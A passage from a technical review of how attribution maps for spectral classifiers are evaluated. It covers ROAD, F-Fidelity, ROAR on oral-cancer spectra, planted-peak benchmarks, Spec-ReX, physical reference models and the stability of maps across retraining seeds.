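4. Repeat with larger shares, and again with the lowest-ranked values removed first.

In a photograph, the four adjacent pixels each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. A channel in a spectrum has only two neighbours, so the equivalent rule is

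$$x_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(x_{i-1} + x_{i+1})$$

for every removed channel. The solution is a straight line across the gap, which with noise added is the same fill that the first version of *SpecReX* used.

The new noisy fill made the test results much more consistent. Rong and colleagues retrained networks and ranked eight attribution methods twice, removing the most relevant pixels first and then the least relevant first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a constant fill and 0.61 with the noisy fill. Retraining also changed the rankings less. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the correlation between the rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. They concluded that researchers could skip retraining, and skipping it cut the running time by about 99%.

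ROAD tests the original model without retraining it, so the altered inputs may not resemble the model's training data. Even when ROAD and retraining rank attribution methods similarly, the accuracies they produce can still differ. With half of the pixels removed according to one method's maps, the original network's accuracy was 45.6%, compared with 67.5% for retrained networks. ROAD cannot show how much of this difference comes from unfamiliar inputs and how much from information that the original network never learned to use.

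Filling a gap in a spectrum with a straight line also hides the gap only where a straight line is normal. This works well in the two-drug example because the altered spectra of both drugs show plain background. If both drugs had peaks at both positions, with different heights, a missing peak would still show which zone the map selected. A generative network could produce a more natural fill, but Rong and colleagues found that theirs added false details, such as new patterns on a dog's coat. A false Raman peak could change the prediction by itself.

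The fill also does not remove the bias toward smooth maps. In experiments by Song and colleagues, Gaussian blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

### F-Fidelity: fine-tune on random masks

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid leakage by adapting the network to masks that have nothing to do with any attribution map:

1. Copy the trained network.
2. Fine-tune the copy, which means training it further, on spectra with up to a share $\beta$ of their channels masked at random.
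3. In each test spectrum, select the $s$ channels that the map ranks highest.
4. Mask a random part of them and check whether the copy still predicts the right class. Repeat this, 50 times by default, and average.
5. Do the same with the lower-ranked channels.

Let $\tilde f$ be the fine-tuned copy, $y_i$ the correct class of spectrum $x_i$, and $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ the spectrum after random removal from the high-ranked and low-ranked channels. The two scores over $n$ spectra are

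$$\mathrm{FFid}^{\pm} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[\tilde f(x_i)=y_i] - P\bigl(\tilde f(x_i^{\pm})=y_i\bigr)\Bigr)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. A faithful map should have a high FFid⁺ and an FFid⁻ near zero. For a spectrum of $d$ channels, the numbers removed are

$$k^+ = \min(\alpha s,\ \beta d), \qquad k^- = \min(\alpha(d-s),\ \beta d)$$

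By default, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1. With 1,000 channels and $s = 100$, the test removes 50 high-ranked channels or 100 low-ranked ones, never more than were removed from the copy's inputs during fine-tuning.

Because one fine-tuned copy serves every attribution method, comparing two methods took 4,026 seconds, against 7,378 for ROAR. But the copy is still a different model, and its predictions agree less with the original's as $\beta$ grows. Fine-tuning also does not always make a network robust to masking. Masking 10% of the pixels lowered an image network's accuracy from 73.2% to 41.8%, and after fine-tuning the same masks had almost no effect. Sensor readings are closer to spectra than images are, and for a convolutional network that detects boiler faults from them, masking lowered accuracy by 24 points before fine-tuning and still by 22 points after it. Fine-tuning raised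 this network's accuracy on intact readings by four points, so the network had changed noticeably.

To test the scores, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a set of maps and checked which scores ranked the noisiest maps last. On sensor recordings of human movement, again with a convolutional network, F-Fidelity and a simpler version that removes random parts of the selected region without fine-tuning both recovered the order perfectly. The simpler version has an advantage for studying an existing spectral model because it tests that model rather than a copy.

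Collinearity between neighbouring channels is another problem for F-Fidelity. If a map highlights a band of 100 channels, removing 50 at random leaves only narrow gaps, and during fine-tuning the copy may learn to recover the band's information from the remaining channels. FFid⁺ could then be close to zero even for a band the original network relies on. Masking whole zones would avoid the narrow gaps, but fine-tuning on such masks could teach the copy to rely on other bands.

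If inputs are masked during the original training, the same model can be both tested and explained. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports that this masking did not reduce performance on any of 16 language datasets. A spectral example is the celery network, which was trained with random gaps. The approach cannot help with a model already trained without gaps.

### The oral-cancer experiment

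Blake and colleagues applied ROAR to infrared spectra of malignant and benign mouth tissue, with two spectra from each sample. The dataset was too small for a neural network, so they used a PLS classifier with three components, which was 93.48% accurate. They had used F-Fidelity for their neural networks, but fine-tuning has no clear meaning for a PLS model, which has to be refitted from scratch.

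They removed the top-ranked channels according to VIP, SHAP and Spec-ReX, their responsibility method, and also removed random channels. They filled the gaps with the overall mean, the mean of the opposite class or zero, refitted the model, and averaged the results over all fills and all shares removed. In the table, a positive number means that accuracy fell, and brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

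| Ranking | Overall fall (percentage points) | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIP | −1.57 [−6.04, 1.45] | −3.47 | 0.51 |
| SHAP | −1.45 [−6.64, 2.17] | −3.24 | 0.51 |
| Spec-ReX | −1.81 [−6.52, 1.33] | −3.94 | 0.51 |
| Random | −1.57 [−6.52, 1.94] | −3.47 | 0.51 |

Overall accuracy rose slightly whichever channels Blake and colleagues removed, but every interval for the change includes zero. VIP and random removal had the same average effect to two decimal places. They conclude that ROAR cannot provide evidence about the methods on such highly correlated data. The dataset may also have been too small to reveal small differences. An accuracy of 93.48% corresponds to 43 correct answers out of 46, and if the test set was that small, each spectrum accounted for 2.2 percentage points of accuracy.

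The methods did differ in tests on the original model. The deletion area, where smaller is better, was 0.43 for both SHAP and Spec-ReX and 0.49 for VIP. The insertion area, where larger is better, was 0.70 for SHAP, 0.69 for Spec-ReX and 0.62 for VIP. VIP therefore did worse than the other two, but without a random ranking for comparison, these results don't show that any of the three did better than chance.

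The main reason for retraining is also weak for this model. A PLS model computes a linear score, $b_0 + \sum_i b_i x_i$, so replacing zone $Z$ with fill values $r_i$ changes the score by exactly

$$\sum_{i \in Z} b_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

whatever the rest of the spectrum looks like. The choice of fill still matters, but a linear model cannot respond unpredictably to a strange input as a neural network can.

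### Information present and information used

A simple model shows why refitting recovers the accuracy. Suppose the classes differ in the amount $c$ of one compound, and each channel measures it as $x_i = c\,s_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise is independent and has variance $\sigma^2$. The best linear estimate of $c$ has an error variance of

$$v = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

If removing channels halves the sum, $v$ doubles. However, patients in the same class also differ in $c$, with variance $\tau^2$, and no number of channels can reduce that. If both amounts and errors follow bell curves, the classes are equally common and their average amounts differ by $\delta$, the accuracy is

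$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sqrt{\tau^2 + v}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a model with 93.5% accuracy whose measurement error $v$ is 1% of $\tau^2$. Removing half of the signal lowers the accuracy of a refitted model only to 93.4%, and removing 90% lowers it to 92.7%. With such small differences, it hardly matters which ranking chose the channels.

The refitted model succeeds because it doubles its weights on the remaining half, which the original model cannot do. If the dataset average fills the gap, the original model's estimate moves only half as far from the average as before. The original model therefore relies heavily on channels that a new model can do without.

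An artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues used in support of ROAR shows the same distinction. Each example has 16 features, given by

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}$$

where the sign of $z$ sets the class, $\eta$ is a disturbance shared by all features, and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise. Only four entries of $a$ are non-zero, so 12 features contain nothing about the class. Hooker and colleagues removed those 12 first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, while with retraining it held until all 12 were gone. They took the early fall as an error of the test without retraining.

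But the best linear model gives the features weights proportional to

$$a - \frac{a \cdot d}{|d|^2 + 0.01}\,d$$

so in general the 12 features have non-zero weights too. The model uses them to cancel the shared disturbance. Once they are gone, a retrained model can cancel it by comparing the four informative features with each other, but the original model fails. The early fall was therefore a correct sign of what the original model used. In a spectrum, such a feature could be a stretch of bare background that a network subtracts from a peak. It reveals nothing about the class by itself, and another stretch could replace it, yet the trained network's predictions depend on it.

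## Planted peaks: testing maps where the right answer is known

Hooker and colleagues made their own artificial dataset, so they knew which features carried information about the class. Planted-peak spectra offer the same advantage in spectroscopy. The experimenter builds classes that differ only in peaks added at chosen positions, and anyone can then check a map against those positions.

### The design and its scores

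A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Generate background spectra that vary randomly in the same way for every class.
2. Add peaks at fixed positions to every spectrum of a class, and often decoy peaks at random positions to all classes.
3. Train a network and confirm that it classifies new spectra well.
4. Compute attribution maps for the test spectra.
5. Compare the maps with the positions of the planted peaks.

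*Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships* (2025) describes a version in which the network predicts a number instead of a class. Each synthetic spectrum had three bell-shaped peaks with random parameters, plus noise, and a transformer estimated the height of the first peak. The transformer's typical error was about 4% of the average height. SHAP and the transformer's attention weights both highlighted a narrow region around the first peak.

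A plot is enough for a result as clear as that, but comparing methods requires scores. Let $G$ be the set of channels that the planted peaks occupy and $A_j$ the map's score in channel $j$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Let $H$ be the highlighted channels, those with scores above a threshold such as 0.5. Then

$$\text{intersection over union} = \frac{|H \cap G|}{|H \cup G|}, \qquad \text{concentration} = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} A_j}{\sum_j A_j}$$

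and the positive hit rate is the share of planted peaks that the highlighted regions touch.

Concentration does not penalise a map for missing a peak. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, a study of images, use the same ratio under the name soft precision and pair it with soft recall, the average score over the channels in $G$. The table shows all four scores for a spectrum of 1,000 channels with three planted peaks, each 20 channels wide:

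| Map | Intersection over union | Concentration | Hit rate | Soft recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the planted channels, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 on ten channels of one peak, 0 elsewhere | 0.17 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 1 on 600 channels that include all the peaks, 0 elsewhere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 on the planted channels, 0.2 elsewhere | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 1 |

A low intersection over union can mean that the map is too narrow or too broad. A map that misses two of the three peaks can still have perfect concentration, and one that highlights more than half of the spectrum can still have a perfect hit rate.

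### The premise that the network uses every planted peak

All four scores compare the map with the data and leave out the model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this wrong by design. The scores measure faithfulness only if the network uses "all and only" the designed features, as Zhang and colleagues put it. In one of their synthetic image sets, the designed features were objects at the centre and at the edge, but a network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A faithful map of that network would score lower for leaving out the centre. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) cites other experiments in which networks did not use the important features of synthetic data.

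The premise that the network uses the planted peaks can easily fail for spectra. If a class has two planted peaks that no other class shares, either one identifies it, so the network doesn't need to learn both. Planted peaks can also be too hard to learn. Wu and colleagues generated synthetic infrared spectra of 100 classes, each with one to three peaks of its own and three to five irrelevant ones. A plain convolutional network did well when the class's own peaks were sharp and tall, but its accuracy dropped significantly when they were wide and weak. If a network hasn't learned the planted peaks, a map that ignores them may be correct. Under standard normal variate scaling, a planted peak also shifts the values of all the other channels, so some information about the class lies outside the planted positions.

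Careful dataset design can make the premise safer. In one dataset in *SpecReX*, the first class had peaks at 250 and 750 cm⁻¹ and the second at 150 and 650 cm⁻¹, with a decoy peak at a random position. A third class contained spectra that lacked one or both of the defining peaks, so a network had to check for both. The network reached 100% accuracy. Two other datasets had one defining peak per class, in one case among 18 bands. Accuracy on these was only about 83%, so it is less certain what those networks had learned.

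The test of the maps in that study was much weaker than the data allowed. The only score was the number of peaks in each map, which averaged between 1 and 23 for SpecReX and between 276 and 601 for three versions of SHAP. This count shows how jagged a map is, but not whether its peaks are in the right place.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the premise by setting a network's weights by hand so that it counts pixels of certain colours. A spectral equivalent would be a filter that measures a peak's height above a line joining its edges. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) discusses another option, which is to explain a transparent model and read the right answer from its coefficients. A PLS model would work, but most attribution methods are meant for opaque models, and success on a linear model may not carry over to them.

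A third approach keeps the trained network and measures what it uses. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the truth about the data from the truth about the model. They use time series rather than spectra, and each series traces the outline of a computer-drawn bird. They measure how much the wings matter by deleting them from the drawing, tracing the outline again and recording the change in the model's output. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered outlines resemble examples the network was trained on. On a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match, the best method, RISE, reached 0.52, LIME 0.44 and KernelSHAP 0.007.

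Deleting one part at a time would work well for planted peaks, because a generator can produce the same spectrum, with the same noise, without one of its peaks, so nobody would need to choose a fill value. But this is still a form of occlusion, so it would miss redundant peaks and favour attribution methods similar to occlusion.

### How Spec-ReX assigns responsibility

Blake and colleagues ran the most detailed planted-peak experiment on spectra. They compared gradient SHAP and Grad-CAM with their own method, Spec-ReX, which looks for the parts of a spectrum that are enough to preserve the model's prediction. Spec-ReX cuts the spectrum into segments, overwrites different combinations of them and runs the model on each altered copy. A segment's responsibility score is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other segments that must keep their real values alongside it to preserve the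 prediction.

If a spectrum is cut into four segments and the second preserves the prediction by itself, its $k$ is 0 and its responsibility is 1. If the second and third preserve the prediction only together, each scores ½. A segment that never helps scores 0. If the model needs all four, each needs the other three and scores ¼, even though removing any one of them changes the prediction. Responsibility therefore measures how close a segment comes to being sufficient alone, not whether it is necessary.

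Spec-ReX then cuts every segment with a non-zero score into smaller pieces and repeats the procedure until it has used up its search budget or no piece preserves the prediction. The search narrows to small regions, so the maps are sparse by design.

### Classes with one, two or three added peaks

For their most controlled experiment, Blake and colleagues mixed library spectra of a phospholipid, phenylalanine, lactate and collagen in equal parts, and added mucin to half of the mixtures. They added noise and shifted the spectra by up to five wavenumbers. The first 4,000 spectra formed class 0, and the other classes had artificial peaks as well:

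| Class | Planted peaks (cm⁻¹) |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | 783 |
| 2 | 497 and 1485 |
| 3 | 1099, 1337 and 1375 |

A small convolutional network classified 99.9% of the test spectra correctly. The table gives the maps' scores for classes 1 to 3. Higher scores are better, except for the deletion area and FFid⁻. The labels in brackets name the reference spectrum for SHAP and the fill for Spec-ReX.

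| Method | Intersection over union | Concentration | Insertion | Deletion | FFid⁺ | FFid⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (spectrum's mean) | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| SHAP (other-class spectrum) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| SHAP (dataset mean) | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Spec-ReX (quadratic) | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
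| Spec-ReX (linear) | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Spec-ReX (minimum) | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Spec-ReX (mean) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The best intersection over union was only 0.10, and the best SHAP variants reached 0.09. The score counts only channels above half of the map's maximum, so a map that marks just the tip of each peak, or only one peak of three, scores poorly even if it highlights nothing else. Concentration separates the methods much more clearly, at 0.56 for Spec-ReX with the quadratic fill against 0.26 for the best of the other methods. Grad-CAM scored only 1%, but its maps marked roughly the right regions. They were slightly off-centre because the last convolutional layer is too coarse to place a narrow peak exactly.

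The comparison was somewhat uneven because Spec-ReX had four variants and Grad-CAM had one. Spec-ReX's lead in concentration also depended on the fill. Blake and colleagues used only the quadratic version of Spec-ReX and the dataset-mean version of SHAP in the later experiments.

The premise is also safer for some classes than for others. Only the peak at 783 cm⁻¹ distinguishes class 1 from class 0, apart from the side effects of scaling. In class 3, any one of the three peaks would be enough to identify the class. The average maps of all three methods highlighted all three peaks, which suggests that the network used every peak across the class as a whole, though it may have relied on just one in some spectra.

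### DNA in simulated mixtures and dried deposits

Blake and colleagues next used their simulated DNA mixtures, in which the network had to detect DNA and could learn any of several DNA peaks to do so. Two of the mixtures contained the phospholipid, phenylalanine and lactate, and one of these also contained collagen and mucin. Two more were the same with DNA added. The known DNA peaks served as the right answer. Because each reference peak was a single point, the concentration metric no longer applied, and they allowed a margin of one wavenumber around each peak when calculating the intersection over union.

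They then repeated the experiment with real samples. They dried small drops of the same four mixtures on a steel slide and measured 16,107 Raman spectra. A third class of simulated spectra of the bare slide gave the network somewhere to put junk. It was 93.3% accurate on replicates that it had not seen in training. The table covers the class with DNA in both experiments:

| Data | Method | Intersection over union | Hit rate | Insertion | Deletion | FFid⁺ | FFid⁻ |
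|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | SHAP | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.071 | 0.034 |
| Simulated | Grad-CAM | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Simulated | Spec-ReX | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Deposits | SHAP | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.05 | −0.002 | 0.115 |
| Deposits | Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.36 | −0.012 | 0.006 |
| Deposits | Spec-ReX | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

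On the simulated mixtures, the three methods gave their highest scores in different parts of the spectrum. Spec-ReX's were near 1336, 1374 and 1419 cm⁻¹, SHAP's near 816 and 1153, and Grad-CAM's near 489, 558, 695 and 769. These results are compatible with the network using some DNA peaks, but the reference list can't show which ones.

On the real deposits, the order by hit rate reversed, with Grad-CAM first and SHAP last. The reference is less reliable here because drying and changes in the molecules' shape can move peaks. The average spectra with and without DNA differed most at 1006 and 1309 cm⁻¹, and only the first is close to a known DNA peak. SHAP's highest score was at 1002 cm⁻¹ for spectra with DNA and at 1001 cm⁻¹ for those without. Blake and colleagues suggest that the network may be detecting a small shift of a peak there. Phenylalanine, which was in every mixture, has a strong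 Raman peak near that position, so the network may have been using DNA's effect on phenylalanine's signal. If so, a faithful map would miss most of the DNA peaks and have a low hit rate.

### What the contradictions say about the perturbation scores

Blake and colleagues explain the disagreements as a trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. A broad map like SHAP's includes more of what the network uses than a sparse map like Spec-ReX's, but also more of what the network doesn't use. Broad maps do better on hit rate and FFid⁺, while sparse maps do better on concentration and FFid⁻. The results on simulated DNA mixtures fit this explanation, with SHAP leading on hit rate and FFid⁺ and Spec-ReX leading on intersection over union and FFid⁻.

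It does not explain everything in the planted-peak experiment, where the right answer is clear enough to test the perturbation scores themselves. Ranking the eight variants by each score and comparing the order with that for concentration gives these rank correlations, where positive values mean that the two scores tend to prefer the same maps:

| Score | Rank correlation with concentration |
|---|---|
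| Deletion area | 0.91 |
| FFid⁻ | 0.20 |
| FFid⁺ | 0.06 |
| Insertion area | −0.14 |

Eight variants of three methods are too few for firm conclusions, but the differences are large. The map with the best insertion area, 0.76, had only 9% of its score on the planted peaks. Spec-ReX has a built-in advantage in this test because it searches for regions that preserve the prediction when a fill replaces everything else, and such regions score well on insertion. SHAP's high scores are scattered over many separate channels. Restoring those channels first produces isolated spikes that no Raman spectrum contains, so SHAP's low insertion areas may be partly due to these unrealistic inputs.

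F-Fidelity barely distinguished the planted peaks from the rest of the spectrum. For SHAP with the dataset mean, removing high-ranked channels lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points and removing low-ranked ones lowered it by 16. The gap between FFid⁺ and FFid⁻ stayed within ±0.03 for all eight variants and was most favourable for Grad-CAM, which had the worst concentration. If the fine-tuned copy had learned to classify spectra despite narrow gaps in a peak, that would explain why removing Spec-ReX's top channels had so little effect.

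The deletion area agreed best with the known answer, but four variants tied at 0.16 even though their concentrations ranged from 0.24 to 0.56. The two scores differ because they measure different properties of a map. Deletion depends on the order in which the map ranks the channels, so once the planted peaks are gone, the amount of attribution given to the other channels has little effect on the deletion area, but it determines the concentration. A researcher can accept a map with a noisy background to find which region matters most, but needs a cleaner one to interpret every highlighted band.

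In the deposits, two perturbation scores for the same maps contradict each other more starkly. SHAP had by far the best deletion area for the DNA class, 0.05, but its ranking looked reversed in the F-Fidelity test, where removing low-ranked channels lowered accuracy by 11.5 percentage points and removing high-ranked ones did not lower it at all. Without a known answer, as in the oral-cancer experiment, no one could tell from the scores alone which to believe.

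### A benchmark with peaks of graded strength

Ribeiro and colleagues planted peaks that separated two classes to different degrees. They generated 242 spectra of 300 channels, with three peaks in both classes:

| Peak position | Average height, class A | Average height, class B |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2.50 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

A PLS model, a support vector machine and a multilayer perceptron all classified every spectrum correctly. SMX summarises each zone of a spectrum as one number, forms rules such as "the number for the first zone is above 3.27", and scores each rule by overwriting the zone in the spectra that satisfy it. For all three models, the top five rules were about the peak at 150, and most of the next few were about the peak at 300. Rules about the peak at 500 and the background scored close to zero. Changing SMX's settings did not alter the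 broad order, although rankings fluctuated more when it used small samples of the spectra.

The zones rank in the expected order, but the test provides little evidence about faithfulness. The class averages differ by 2.40, 1.20 and 0.05 at the three peaks, so ranking the zones by that difference gives the same order without any model. Two accurate models could also use different peaks, because the peak at 150 separates the classes completely and a threshold on the height of the peak at 300 would be right about 98% of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues used these data to check SMX's settings and did not run SHAP or the other methods on them.

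Adding a second model would make the benchmark more demanding. The experimenter could train it on spectra in which the peak at 150 is the same in both classes, then explain both models on the original test spectra. A faithful method should rank 150 first for the original model and 300 first for the second, while a method that only describes the data would give the same ranking for both.

### Comparing maps with a radiative transfer model

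Physics can sometimes predict where a substance should affect existing spectra, in which nobody can plant peaks. Lopatin, Kattenborn and colleagues (2026), in *Turning spectra into images improves plant trait retrieval with 2D-CNNs*, trained a network to estimate eight plant traits from reflected light at 1,721 wavelengths. They folded each spectrum into a square image for the network, computed integrated gradients with the average training image as the reference, and unfolded the resulting maps.

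For comparison they used PROSAIL, a radiative transfer model, which simulates how leaves and canopies absorb and scatter light. They varied one trait at a time over its full range in 25 steps, and calculated how much the reflectance changed at each wavelength relative to its average. They then correlated this sensitivity curve with the map for the same trait. The table also gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in each trait that the network's predictions explain:

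| Trait | Correlation of map with simulation | $R^2$ of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Protein | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Leaf water | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Anthocyanins | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Chlorophyll | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Leaf mass per area | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Carbon-based constituents | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Carotenoids | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Leaf area index | −0.11 | 0.60 |

The average correlation was 0.16. Both curves are smooth, so their values at the 1,721 wavelengths are far from independent, and two unrelated smooth curves could easily have a correlation that high.

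The network predicted carotenoids as accurately as protein, although the carotenoid map had a correlation of only 0.06 with the simulation. Carotenoids absorb weakly at 440–520 nm, but the map highlighted wavelengths around 703 nm, where reflectance rises steeply at the edge of chlorophyll's absorption. Lopatin and colleagues conclude that the network infers carotenoids from chlorophyll, since the two pigments vary together. If so, the map is faithful and should disagree with the simulation. But the low correlation can't be used to rule out the possibility that the network uses the 440–520 nm band and the map is wrong.

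A physical reference therefore tests plausibility more than faithfulness. PROSAIL's curve is calculated without using the network, so it would be the same for any network trained on these traits. Comparing a map with this curve is more objective than comparing it with a spectroscopist's expectations, but both comparisons mainly test whether the map makes physical sense.

The physical curve is not a reliable guide to what a good model should use. Reflectance at a wavelength may respond strongly to leaf mass but also to canopy structure, so a model does better with a weaker but more specific signal. In the simulation, leaf mass had its greatest effect near 1073 nm, where scattering within the canopy dominates, but the network's map peaked near 2144 nm, where cellulose and lignin absorb. The curve also depends on how sensitivity is measured. Lopatin and colleagues used relative changes because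 absolute changes peaked on the bright near-infrared plateau for every constituent.

Their best evidence for the carotenoid explanation comes from field campaigns they left out of training. On these, the four best versions of their network predicted carotenoids less accurately than an earlier one-dimensional network, but water and dry matter more accurately. This would make sense if the carotenoid estimates depend on a link with chlorophyll that varies between campaigns. Ablation would test the map more directly. If the map is faithful, overwriting the wavelengths around 703 nm should increase the error in the carotenoid estimates much more than overwriting 440–520 nm.

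## Seed variation: does the map survive retraining?

Lopatin and colleagues trained their plant-trait network three times with different training seeds, which fix the initial weights and the order of the training data. They then averaged the three sets of integrated gradients to produce the maps they compared with simulated reflectance. Accuracy barely depended on the seed, with a mean $R^2$ of 0.684 and a standard deviation of 0.001. The three runs' maps could still have differed, because two networks can be equally accurate while using different parts of the spectrum.

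### Rerunning the explainer and retraining the model

A map can change from one run to the next because the attribution method is random or because the model is new. SmoothGrad adds random noise, and LIME and KernelSHAP draw random subsets of zones, so these methods have an explainer seed. Measuring its effect takes three steps:

1. Train one model and keep it fixed.
2. Explain the same spectra several times, changing only the explainer seed.
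3. Compare every pair of maps of the same spectrum.

Any variation comes from the attribution method, and drawing more samples usually reduces it. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM use no random numbers, so they always pass, whether or not they are faithful.

The retraining test changes the model instead:

1. Train several models on the same data with the same settings but different training seeds.
2. Check that they are about equally accurate, and count how often their predictions agree.
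3. Explain the same test spectra with every model.
4. Compare the maps from every pair of models.

$M$ models form $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, so ten models give 45. The pairs are not independent, because one unusual model affects nine of them.

A retraining test also picks up the explainer's own noise. If that noise is independent from run to run and equally strong for both models, then roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{rerun}} \times r_{\text{true}}$$

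where $r_{\text{rerun}}$ is the correlation between two runs on one model and $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between the two models' maps without noise. An observed correlation of 0.6 reflects a real difference between the models if $r_{\text{rerun}}$ is 1. If $r_{\text{rerun}}$ is also 0.6, the noise explains all of it. A study that uses a random method therefore needs both tests.

### Measures of similarity

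Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves, so a few tall peaks can dominate it. It also drops sharply when a narrow peak in one map moves by a few channels. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the scores, but it gives hundreds of irrelevant channels as much weight as the important ones. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked channels or zones that two maps have in common. It ignores the order within the top $k$ and everything ranked lower.

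Rank-biased overlap combines the overlaps at every depth $d$ and gives the top of the list the most weight. For two rankings $S$ and $T$,

$$\mathrm{RBO}(S,T) = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|S_{1:d} \cap T_{1:d}|}{d}$$

where $S_{1:d}$ is the set of the first $d$ items in $S$, and $p$, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the weights shrink. With $p = 0.7$, the first three depths have weights of 0.30, 0.21 and 0.147. The measures can disagree even about a small change to a ranking of ten zones:

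| Change to the ranking | Spearman | Top-5 overlap | RBO ($p = 0.7$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the zones in places 1 and 2 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Swap the zones in places 5 and 6 | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.99 |

Ribeiro and colleagues tested SMX, which scores rules about spectral zones using random subsamples of the spectra. They kept each trained model fixed, ran SMX and permutation importance with ten explainer seeds each, and compared the 45 pairs of rankings from each method using rank-biased overlap with $p = 0.7$. They reported that SMX was steadier than permutation importance for support vector machines ($p$-value 0.016), with no detectable difference for PLS (0.195) or multilayer perceptrons (0.313).

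The direction of the one significant result is uncertain. The paper defines the difference as the instability of permutation importance minus that of SMX, and gives a median of −0.305 for support vector machines. By that definition, permutation importance was more stable, so either the sign or the definition is probably wrong.

The rankings were also hard to compare fairly. SMX ranked at most 176 rules on any dataset, while permutation importance ranked between 374 and 1,166 channels. If two neighbouring channels on one peak swap places, the overlap falls even though the same peak still matters. Converting both rankings to zones first would have removed this disadvantage for permutation importance. Ribeiro and colleagues left out SHAP because it was deterministic in their configuration. But KernelSHAP samples subsets, so identical results may only mean that it used the same random draws each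 time.

### Two identical channels

Suppose two neighbouring channels always carry the same mean-centred signal $u$, and a model has to predict $u$. With one training seed the model learns $f = x_1$, and with another it learns $f = x_2$. The two trained models make identical predictions for every real spectrum.

Gradient times input gives the two channels the scores $(u, 0)$ for one model and $(0, u)$ for the other. The maps have no highlighted channel in common. If the spectrum also has 998 channels that neither model uses, the Pearson correlation between the maps is −0.001. But the total for the zone containing both channels is $u$ in each map. The same is true for any weights that add up to 1, because

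$$w_1 u + w_2 u = (w_1 + w_2)\,u = u$$

The totals have to keep the signs of the scores. With weights of 10 and −9, for example, the absolute scores add up to $19u$ instead of $u$.

A linear model trained by plain gradient descent shows how the seed can have a lasting effect. The two channels always have equal values, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount. Their sum converges to 1, but the difference between them keeps the value set by the training seed. A penalty on squared weights gradually removes the difference, whereas a penalty on absolute weights does not favour an equal split over giving all the weight to one channel.

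Zone totals agree across retrained models only if the interchangeable channels lie in the same zone. If each model uses a different peak of one compound, such as DNA, and those peaks are in different zones, the totals differ.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a version of this result that holds for models of any data. They call a ranking faithful if it reflects the model, stable if it survives retraining, and complete if it ranks every pair of features. If retraining can produce one model that relies more on feature $j$ and another that relies more on feature $k$, no ranking method can have all three properties. A faithful method must rank $j$ above $k$ for one model and $k$ above $j$ for the other, but a stable method must give the same order for both. A method can avoid this conflict only by reporting a tie, which makes the ranking incomplete.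 For two equivalent features, a faithful ranking can reverse in half of all retrainings.

The theorem still allows some rankings of spectral zones to be stable. If one zone is much more informative than another, all accurate models may rely on it more. For interchangeable channels, the practical remedy is to score the zone as a whole instead of ranking the channels within it.

### Different models or an unreliable method

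A map that changes after retraining may describe two different models correctly, or the method may be unreliable. Ablation on each model can distinguish these cases. In the two-channel example, replacing a channel with its average value lowers the output by these amounts:

| Model | Replace channel 1 | Replace channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $f = x_1$ | $u$ | 0 |
| $f = x_2$ | 0 | $u$ |

Each map is accurate only for its own model. If an unreliable method highlighted channel 2 for the model $f = x_1$, ablation would expose the mistake, because replacing that channel doesn't change the model's output.

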